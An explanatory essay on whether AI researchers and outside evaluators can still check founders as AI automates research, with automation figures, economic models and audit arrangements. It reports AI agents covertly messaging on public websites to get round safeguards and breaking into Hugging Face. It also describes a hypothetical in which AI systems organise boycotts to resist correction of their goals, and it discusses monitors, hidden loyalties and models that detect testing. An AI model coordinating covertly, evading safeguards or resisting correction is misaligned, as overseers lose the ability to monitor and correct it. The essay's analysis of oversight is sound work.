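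The argument depends on AI far more capable than any available when Forethought published it in April 2025. Davidson and his colleagues also didn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because there would be pressure to make it respect laws and ethical norms. A company could train its systems to refuse certain orders, but a controlling founder would have a large say in which ones.

In May 2026 Lovely applied similar reasoning to AI researchers. He thought they had great power because companies could not train better models without them, but that they were working to make themselves unnecessary. If they succeeded, companies could buy chips in place of their most expensive employees, and the researchers would lose their leverage before everyone else did. He believed staff could influence a decision such as whether to sign a Pentagon contract, but he did not expect them to talk their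 employers out of automating research, which the companies wanted more than anything else.

In his title, Lovely describes AI workers' power as "near its peak". He had heard growing talk that full automation of AI research might come in 2026, but he thought it would take longer. Whether he is right about the peak depends on how much of the research AI can already do, and on whether AI makes the remaining researchers more or less valuable.

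### How much of the research do AI systems do?

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. At the same time as the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

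OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the report's main results alongside Anthropic's closest equivalent.

| Company | What it measured | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
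| OpenAI | The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so agents were not doing 46% of the company's research. The mix of tasks also changed during the year. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved.

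A straight line through the March and October figures reaches 100% in about February 2028, almost exactly when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. Progress will probably slow before then, because the hardest tasks are likely to take longest to automate. Running a project that takes months would also require more than finishing every four-hour task.

The success rate varies greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research. Both of these kinds of task are engineering, so OpenAI's results don't fit a pattern in which AI takes over the engineering first and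 the research later.

Agents already work more hours than people in OpenAI's research organisation. In mid-August the organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. If each researcher worked eight hours, agents accounted for about 85% of the combined time. But hours are a poor measure of output. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce important insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

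For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into 378 detailed types, and rated how far AI had taken over each type. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The article also reports that AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. Claude produced many of the ratings, so the 26% figure is partly its own assessment of its work.

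METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a more modest estimate than these percentages might suggest. The nonprofit found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. It had no controlled experiment to rely on, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

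Meta and xAI, the two founder-controlled companies, have worse models than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have probably automated less of their research, unless they use their rivals' systems. Some of xAI's programmers did use Claude instead of Grok. A founder who replaced his researchers with a competitor's AI would depend less on his staff but more on the competitor, which could raise its price or cut him off. To avoid depending on either, he would need a good model of his own, and for now he needs researchers to build one.

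### Does AI replace researchers or depend on them?

AI is a substitute for researchers if it can replace their work, and a complement if its output still depends on theirs. A lot of employee leverage turns on this distinction. Economists often describe it with a formula like this one:

Y = (0.5A^r + 0.5H^r)^(1/r)

Y is the amount of research a company produces, A is AI labour and H is human labour. The number r sets how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and a unit of either adds the same amount to output. At r = −1 they are complements, and a shortage of one limits output however much the company has of the other. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured r for AI research.

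Suppose a company has ten units of AI labour and one of human labour, and 30% of the staff walk out, cutting human labour to 0.7 units. If AI and people are substitutes, output falls from 5.5 to 5.35, or about 3%. If they are complements, output falls from 1.82 to 1.31, or about 28%.

The gap between the two cases widens as the company adds more AI.

| Units of AI labour (A) | Fall in output if substitutes | Fall in output if complements |
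|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 18% |
| 10 | 3% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 30% |

Extra AI labour makes a walkout almost harmless if AI can substitute for employees, but more damaging if AI complements them, because the people who leave would have been directing much more machine work. For the 300 researchers in the earlier example, a nine-month wait for replacements would delay the company by about a week if AI could substitute for them, and by about two and a half months if it couldn't.

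The owner might try to make up for the missing staff by running more AI. He would need only 3% more if AI and human labour are substitutes, but if they are complements, even unlimited AI labour would raise output only to 1.4, well below the 1.82 he had before the walkout.

At present, AI seems to complement researchers more than it replaces them across the research process as a whole. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had intervened at least once. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottlenecks.

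Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has made a similar point about programming. If people spend half their time on work that AI can't speed up, even instant, free code can at most double what they produce. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

But an owner may lose less than 28% from a walkout, because the formula leaves out computing power, which also limits research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress. The post's reading of the AI Futures Project's model gives about eight times, and Anthropic's own estimate implies about 40. If the same relationships held in reverse, losing 30% of the labour would slow progress by between 7% and 14%. This inference is rough, because losing workers usually affects output more than adding them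 does.

A strike against a single AI project may cost the owner much less than the project is worth, because the owner could put the computing power to other uses. OpenAI's response to a security scare offers some evidence of this. On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company imposed tighter rules on where staff could run it. In the following week, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by shifting computing power to other models. If engineers at xAI refused to work on one model, Musk could likewise use the idle chips for another or rent them out.

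In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. By that estimate, six people with the agents would be about as productive as a team of ten without them. If the agents were perfect substitutes for people, they would be doing the work of four, so A in the formula would be 0.4, far below ten.

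An owner who lost 40% of his researchers but kept his agents would then get about as much research done as he did before he had agents. He would still lose ground to competitors who had both. For Musk and Zuckerberg, who are already behind, their position relative to rivals probably matters more than the absolute amount of research they get done.

### The last people whose work AI can't do

AI can complement researchers one year and replace them the next. Each time it learns to do another part of the job, the people who did that part lose leverage, and those who do the remaining parts may gain some. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and AI takes over everything except the work of 100 of them. If the whole process still depends on those 100, then 30 people can stop 30% of it, which used to take 300. Thirty people can meet in one room to find out whether they agree, without a public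 list of signatures.

A small group may therefore not yet have reached the peak in leverage that Lovely describes, even if most researchers have passed theirs. But the group's small size also helps the owner, who can afford much larger raises for 100 people than for 1,000.

The owner can also choose which 100 to keep. If 300 of the original 1,000 object to how he runs the company and he picks at random, about 30 of the last 100 would be objectors. If he could identify four out of five objectors and exclude them, about eight would be left. Petitions make objectors easier to identify, since most people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave their names. He has less choice if the remaining work requires rare skills. If only 120 people in the company can do it, he will have to keep some who disagree with him.

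It is hard to predict who these people will be. Senior researchers with good judgement about which ideas to try are the obvious candidates. Going by OpenAI's success rates, they may also include the engineers who write the code that serves models, who have much less public standing than a chief scientist. Technicians who replace failed chips in data centres will also be necessary until robots can do their work, but other technicians could presumably take over from them.

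On one view, safety researchers have had little leverage of their own. Companies fund safety work partly because the researchers who build the models care about it and might leave without it. Safety researchers therefore depend on their colleagues' bargaining power, and would lose it if AI replaced those colleagues. AI that did much of the safety work would weaken them further.

The opposite view is that human safety researchers would be harder to replace than most employees. Much of their job is to find out whether an AI system can be trusted, and a company that gives this job to the same system has less reason to believe the answer, especially if the system can tell when it is being tested. Which view is right may depend on the owner. A careful owner would keep human safety researchers longer than almost anyone else, but a careless one could dismiss them first and still build the next model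 on schedule.

The last employees an owner needs will have little time to use their leverage. An owner who expects AI to take over their work in six months can agree to their demands and break the promise after that. Google dropped its weapons pledge while it still needed its researchers, so a promise to people the company no longer needed would be even less reliable. These employees would do better to ask for something the owner could not easily take back, such as support for a law or a contract with an outside body that can enforce it.

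Researchers could also use their leverage to resist automation. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* moved in this direction, and Pachocki's post shows that even the people in charge of the work may want it to slow down. But no group of staff is known to have refused to automate their own jobs, and a researcher who refused alone would mostly just leave the work to a colleague.

### Workers and witnesses

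Automation threatens employee leverage in two ways. It can make staff less necessary, so the owner has less to fear from a strike, and it can leave them knowing less about what the owner is doing, so he has less to fear from a leak or a report to a regulator. Either can happen without the other. A supervisor who only approves the work of AI agents may be easy to replace but still see a great deal, while an engineer the company can't do without may know nothing about a project on another floor.

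A strike needs many people, but a warning needs only one person who knows what is happening, understands it, and is willing to tell someone. Suppose each employee who knows of a dangerous decision has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others.

| Employees who know | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 3 | 6% |

The 2% is invented, and real colleagues influence each other, but the pattern would be similar for other small percentages. The chance that at least one person speaks up falls only slightly when the number of witnesses drops from 1,000 to 100, but it falls sharply when the number drops from 100 to ten. Choosing people for loyalty reduces the chance further. If each of the last ten had only a 0.5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be about 5%.

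For a company as a whole, employees will probably lose the power to withhold labour before they lose the power to report what they know. A company is likely to keep many employees after AI could do most of their work, because it wants someone to check the results, its managers are cautious, or dismissing thousands of staff is unpleasant and expensive. These employees could no longer hurt the owner by leaving, but they could still tell a regulator or a reporter what they had seen.

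Automated AI research may remove the human witnesses to a single secret project before it ends employees' leverage over the company. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to hide a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system without other people noticing, because the technical work would be too large. A chief executive with exclusive use of a capable automated researcher could have AI do all of that work. The rest of the company might still depend on its human staff as much as ever, so they could stop the project by striking, but they wouldn't know about it.

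This second possibility is more worrying for a founder-controlled company because it could arrive well before full automation. It only requires AI good enough to let three people do work that used to take 50 on a single project. No one has shown that such a project exists at any AI company.

Employees who stay can also become less able to notice and report what their company does. In August, Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions inside the company. An automated monitor blocked about one in every 47,000. Other monitors reviewed what the agents had already done and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority went to human reviewers, IT之家 reports. That is about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Engineers also check what their own agents produce, and nobody could read everything, so reviewing so few transcripts may be a sensible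 use of people's time. But an employee who sees only a summary of an agent's work will not notice what the summary leaves out.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to talk to each other less about technical problems. Its September report describes a fall in questions on one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for help, probably because agents now answer many of them. Attendance declined at the regular sessions that several teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These conversations gave people on one team some idea of what another was doing, though nobody had set them up as a form of oversight.

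Security rules can also reduce the number of people who know what a company's best models can do. Many employees at AI companies can use versions of new models with few safety restrictions. Forethought expects companies to limit this access as the models become more dangerous, and executives to demand exemptions for themselves. OpenAI had a good reason to confine Astra to more secure research environments in August, and nothing suggests that its executives exempted themselves. But an owner who wanted to keep his best model's abilities secret from most of his staff could give the same reason, and they would find it hard to object.

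### How anyone could tell

The clearest sign that researchers had lost their leverage would be a company that lost much of its research staff, did not replace them, and still released its next model on time with no loss of quality. Falling pay would be weaker evidence, because a drop in the stock market could also cause it. If AI and people remain complements for a while, pay should first rise sharply for a shrinking number of researchers.

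By these tests, researchers still had considerable leverage in late 2026. Companies were competing for individual researchers, and Musk had bought Cursor partly for its programmers. He would have had less reason to buy it if AI agents could have done their work.

A loss of witnesses is harder to detect from outside. If leaks became rare, the company might be behaving better, its staff might be more afraid of dismissal, or fewer people might know anything worth leaking. Several numbers would help to separate these explanations:

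- How many employees can use the most capable internal model, and whether any executive can use it without leaving a record that others can read.
- How many people have to agree before a large training run starts or a safety test is cancelled.
- What share of the agents' work a person reads in full.
- How many people, outside the owner's immediate circle, know about each major project.

Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it oversees its agents, and OpenAI has said that companies should have to report their progress towards automated research. Such disclosures could sensibly include the number of people who know about each project, though a founder who wanted to hide a project could leave it out.

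The strongest evidence would be a serious decision that no ordinary employee had known about and that outsiders discovered long afterwards. Because this evidence would emerge only after the decision had taken effect, the access figures are more useful, provided that someone other than the owner can check them.

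## Could AI systems or outside auditors do what a dissenting employee does?

An employee who objects to an order can refuse to carry it out or report it to somebody. If AI takes over the employee's work, a company could train its models to refuse some orders, and outside evaluators working in its offices could report some of them. AI companies have begun to try both, but for now the company that owns the AI writes its rules and decides what most evaluators may see.

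### AI that declines

Forethought, whose report on coups described how obedient AI could replace reluctant staff, also proposed that AI developers publish rules for their models' behaviour, including that the models follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Models that do AI research would also refuse to help anyone get round the company's security or give a later model a hidden loyalty, meaning a concealed tendency to serve one person. Several independent groups would test whether the models followed the rules, and auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the models, their training data and the training code. Forethought wanted the security protecting these measures to hold even against the company's senior executives.

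Anthropic published the best-known rule of this kind in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its model, Claude, should think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have usually needed. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, or an employee might refuse to break antitrust law, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, calls this treatment of conscientious objection the most striking part of the document.

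Employees may object on grounds of conscience to many things that a rule about seizing power doesn't cover. Google's staff objected to a lawful military contract, and Musk's hypothetical order to release Grok without its biological-weapon tests would be lawful too. Claude might refuse that order, because the constitution also lets it decline work it considers seriously unethical, but that would depend on how it judged the particular request.

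Anthropic also restricts how Claude may dissent. Claude can say that it disagrees and can decline a task, but it should not resist retraining or being shut down. For now, it should also more or less rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic doesn't trust its judgement about when to do so. These limits are sensible, since a model with mistaken values would be dangerous if nobody could correct it. Under them, though, Claude can object mildly and refuse, but it can't quit or blow the whistle as an employee can.

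OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode civic participation. It puts less emphasis on improper orders from the company itself. xAI publishes Grok's standing instructions, which mostly concern how to answer users, and Meta publishes policies on what customers may do with its models. Neither of these founder-controlled companies seems to have published a rule that its AI should refuse to help the company's founder take power.

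### The owner can change the AI's mind

A founder can dismiss an engineer who refuses an order, but dismissal doesn't change her conscience or make her forget what he asked her to do. An AI system belongs to the company, so if it refuses, the founder can have it retrained or replaced, leaving no former employee who knows about the order.

Calling the rules a constitution does not solve this problem. As Lawfare points out, a political constitution protects people by limiting their rulers' power, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for shaping the model and not a source of legal liability, so an outsider probably couldn't sue Anthropic for departing from it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thought it much too early to make the text hard to amend, because Anthropic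 will learn a lot and need to correct it. He is probably right, but keeping the text easy to amend also makes it easy for Anthropic to weaken the rules.

xAI has shown how quickly an AI's behaviour can change. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Two months later, users noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, nobody had told it to do this, and the model had inferred that it should agree with the company. xAI changed the instructions in both cases. If its explanations are right, one person could alter what Grok told millions of people, and an AI can start deferring to its owner without an order from him.

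Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice, unlike people. Suppose an improper task needs ten workers, each with a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is under 3% if they are people who decide independently, but 70% if they are copies of a model that all decide alike. This similarity would be an advantage if the model refused reliably, because every copy would refuse. But the owner would have to retrain only one model to make them all comply.

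If a model refuses inconsistently, the owner can ask again. If it refuses nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, the owner has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A human engineer would remember the earlier requests and might mention them to a colleague.

### Could AI workers go on strike?

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, asked in June 2026 whether AI systems might influence a company's leaders as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. He thought they would struggle to gain similar leverage, even once they were as important to the company as its human workers. If some stopped work, the company could restore earlier copies from backups, and the strikers would have to win over those copies too. Current AI systems also have little ability to make their goals last, and he thought separate copies would find it hard to communicate through a channel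 the company didn't control.

AI systems would therefore mostly need help from people. McCluskey imagined an AI persuading a few well-known bloggers to pass on its complaint that someone at the company had lied to it about something important. The AI would explain that it had tried and failed to negotiate, and would ask the public to boycott the company until the liar was disciplined. He thought this could be nearly feasible within a year.

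McCluskey did not know whether such a boycott would be good. It might force a reckless chief executive to be more careful, but an AI might also use it to stop the company from improving the AI's goals. He expected AI companies to respond to the first boycott by training later models to be more subservient, so the tactic might work only once.

He later added a correction. When he wrote that AI systems would find it hard to communicate, a significant number of OpenAI's systems had already been doing so for a month without anyone noticing. A letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) refers to nearly 20,000 covert messages that the agents posted on public websites over several weeks.

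The agents were getting round OpenAI's safeguards and showed no sign of objecting to anything the company had done. So AI systems may be able to organise sooner than McCluskey expected, but a responsible company now has a strong reason to prevent them from doing so, and the same precautions would protect a founder who simply disliked being refused.

### Making the rules harder to change

One reply to the objection is that published rules are harder to weaken unnoticed than private ones. If xAI promised that Grok would refuse to help anyone seize power, users could test whether it did, and journalists would report the promise's removal. But the public can test only the models it can use. Anthropic's constitution covers its main, generally available models, and the company also has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. A founder who wanted an obedient AI for his own projects would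 not need to change the public model.

Another safeguard is to require several people to approve any change to a model's rules or training. After the incident in May 2025, xAI said it would stop employees from changing Grok's instructions without review. Review helps against a rogue employee, but a controlling founder can choose the reviewers and dismiss them. The reviewers would at least be witnesses, and if each of five reviewers has a 2% chance of reporting a dangerous decision, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%.

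Forethought conceded that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still thought they would help, partly because a leader may consider a power grab only when a clear opportunity appears. It also listed two safeguards that a leader could not remove alone: government oversight of the company and contract terms that the technology itself enforces. These are the strongest replies to the objection that a leader could remove the safeguards, because they depend on people who do not work for the founder.

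Outside testing also depends on people inside the company, because someone would have to give the tester access. The tester could then check whether the model the company uses internally follows its published rules and whether it has hidden loyalties.

### What OpenAI promised its evaluators

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The company may already have used the model internally for months, the danger may depend on how well the company monitors it, and the model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators often get little information and time. An EU code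 of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

In September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic said it would bring evaluators inside the company. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed a group of safety researchers, Korbak and colleagues, who worried that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to give outside auditors less access.

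OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the actual programme on 16 November. It involves four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, which works on site for six weeks from early December.
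- The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw reasoning. It can also read selected safety tests and many records of earlier runs.
- The team can ask for more, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models.
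- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

Transluce itself called this access "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise.

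The restrictions on talking to staff matter most for a comparison with whistleblowing. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A worried engineer therefore can't use these evaluators to get a warning out in confidence.

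Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

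By early December OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and accused Meinke of trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Before the dispute, Apollo had said the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). The talks may still produce better access, so it is too early to call the pilot a failure.

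The dispute also shows an advantage evaluators have over employees. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's limits affect its work. Meinke does not work for OpenAI, so he could criticise it without risking being fired or losing unvested shares. But evaluators depend on the company for future access and may soften their criticism to keep it.

These arrangements would be weaker under a controlling founder. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a board that can dismiss Altman, so an alarming report could lead the board to act against his wishes. A similar committee at SpaceX could not remove Musk. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

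### Evaluators whom a founder did not invite

Illinois will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. It was the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's legislators are also interested in mandatory audits, though News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and the pitfalls of that work.

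A founder cannot lawfully refuse an Illinois audit, which makes it a stronger check than OpenAI's pilot. But he would presumably still choose the auditor and could replace them the next year, as companies do with their financial auditors. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. An annual audit is also more likely to detect a breach of the company's own safety rules after the fact than to prevent it.

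The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bill's sponsors appear to be Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, based on a November 2026 announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after enactment, so even if the bill became law in early 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

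The table compares these arrangements with the voluntary audits that Zuckerberg, Musk and other AI leaders promised in the White House accord. It gives the most likely answer where the public accounts are unclear.

| | Who appoints them | What they see | Whom they tell | Can a controlling founder remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators like those in OpenAI's pilot | The company | What the company allows | The public, with redactions, and sometimes a board committee | Yes |
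| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably the company | The company's internal controls | A board committee | Yes |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Probably the company | Probably enough to check that it obeys the law | Probably the state | He could change auditors but not do without one |
| Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | The government | Work inside the company | Probably the new regulator | No |

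Government evaluators would be the most independent of the founder, but they might depend too much on the president. The Commerce Department already has a centre that tests AI, CAISI, which is supposed to be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A founder who could not dismiss an evaluator might still complain to the president, whom Zuckerberg, for example, could easily reach.

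OpenAI instead objects that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and says companies can keep themselves safe by inviting in organisations like Apollo, according to Faisal. The first point may well be true today, but a government could hire or pay the same specialists and give them access the company could not withdraw. The second point is harder to accept while Apollo is complaining about its access.

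If Musk gave his hypothetical order to release Grok untested, an annual auditor might find out months later. An auditor under the accord would report to directors who cannot overrule Musk. A government evaluator in the building could warn the regulator the same day, and the regulator could block the release. But the evaluator would first have to learn of the order, which Musk might give in a meeting of three people. Von Arx told NPR that outside researchers need to interview employees because "They tell you what you're missing." Even an evaluator whom Musk could not remove might need someone from that meeting to disclose the order.
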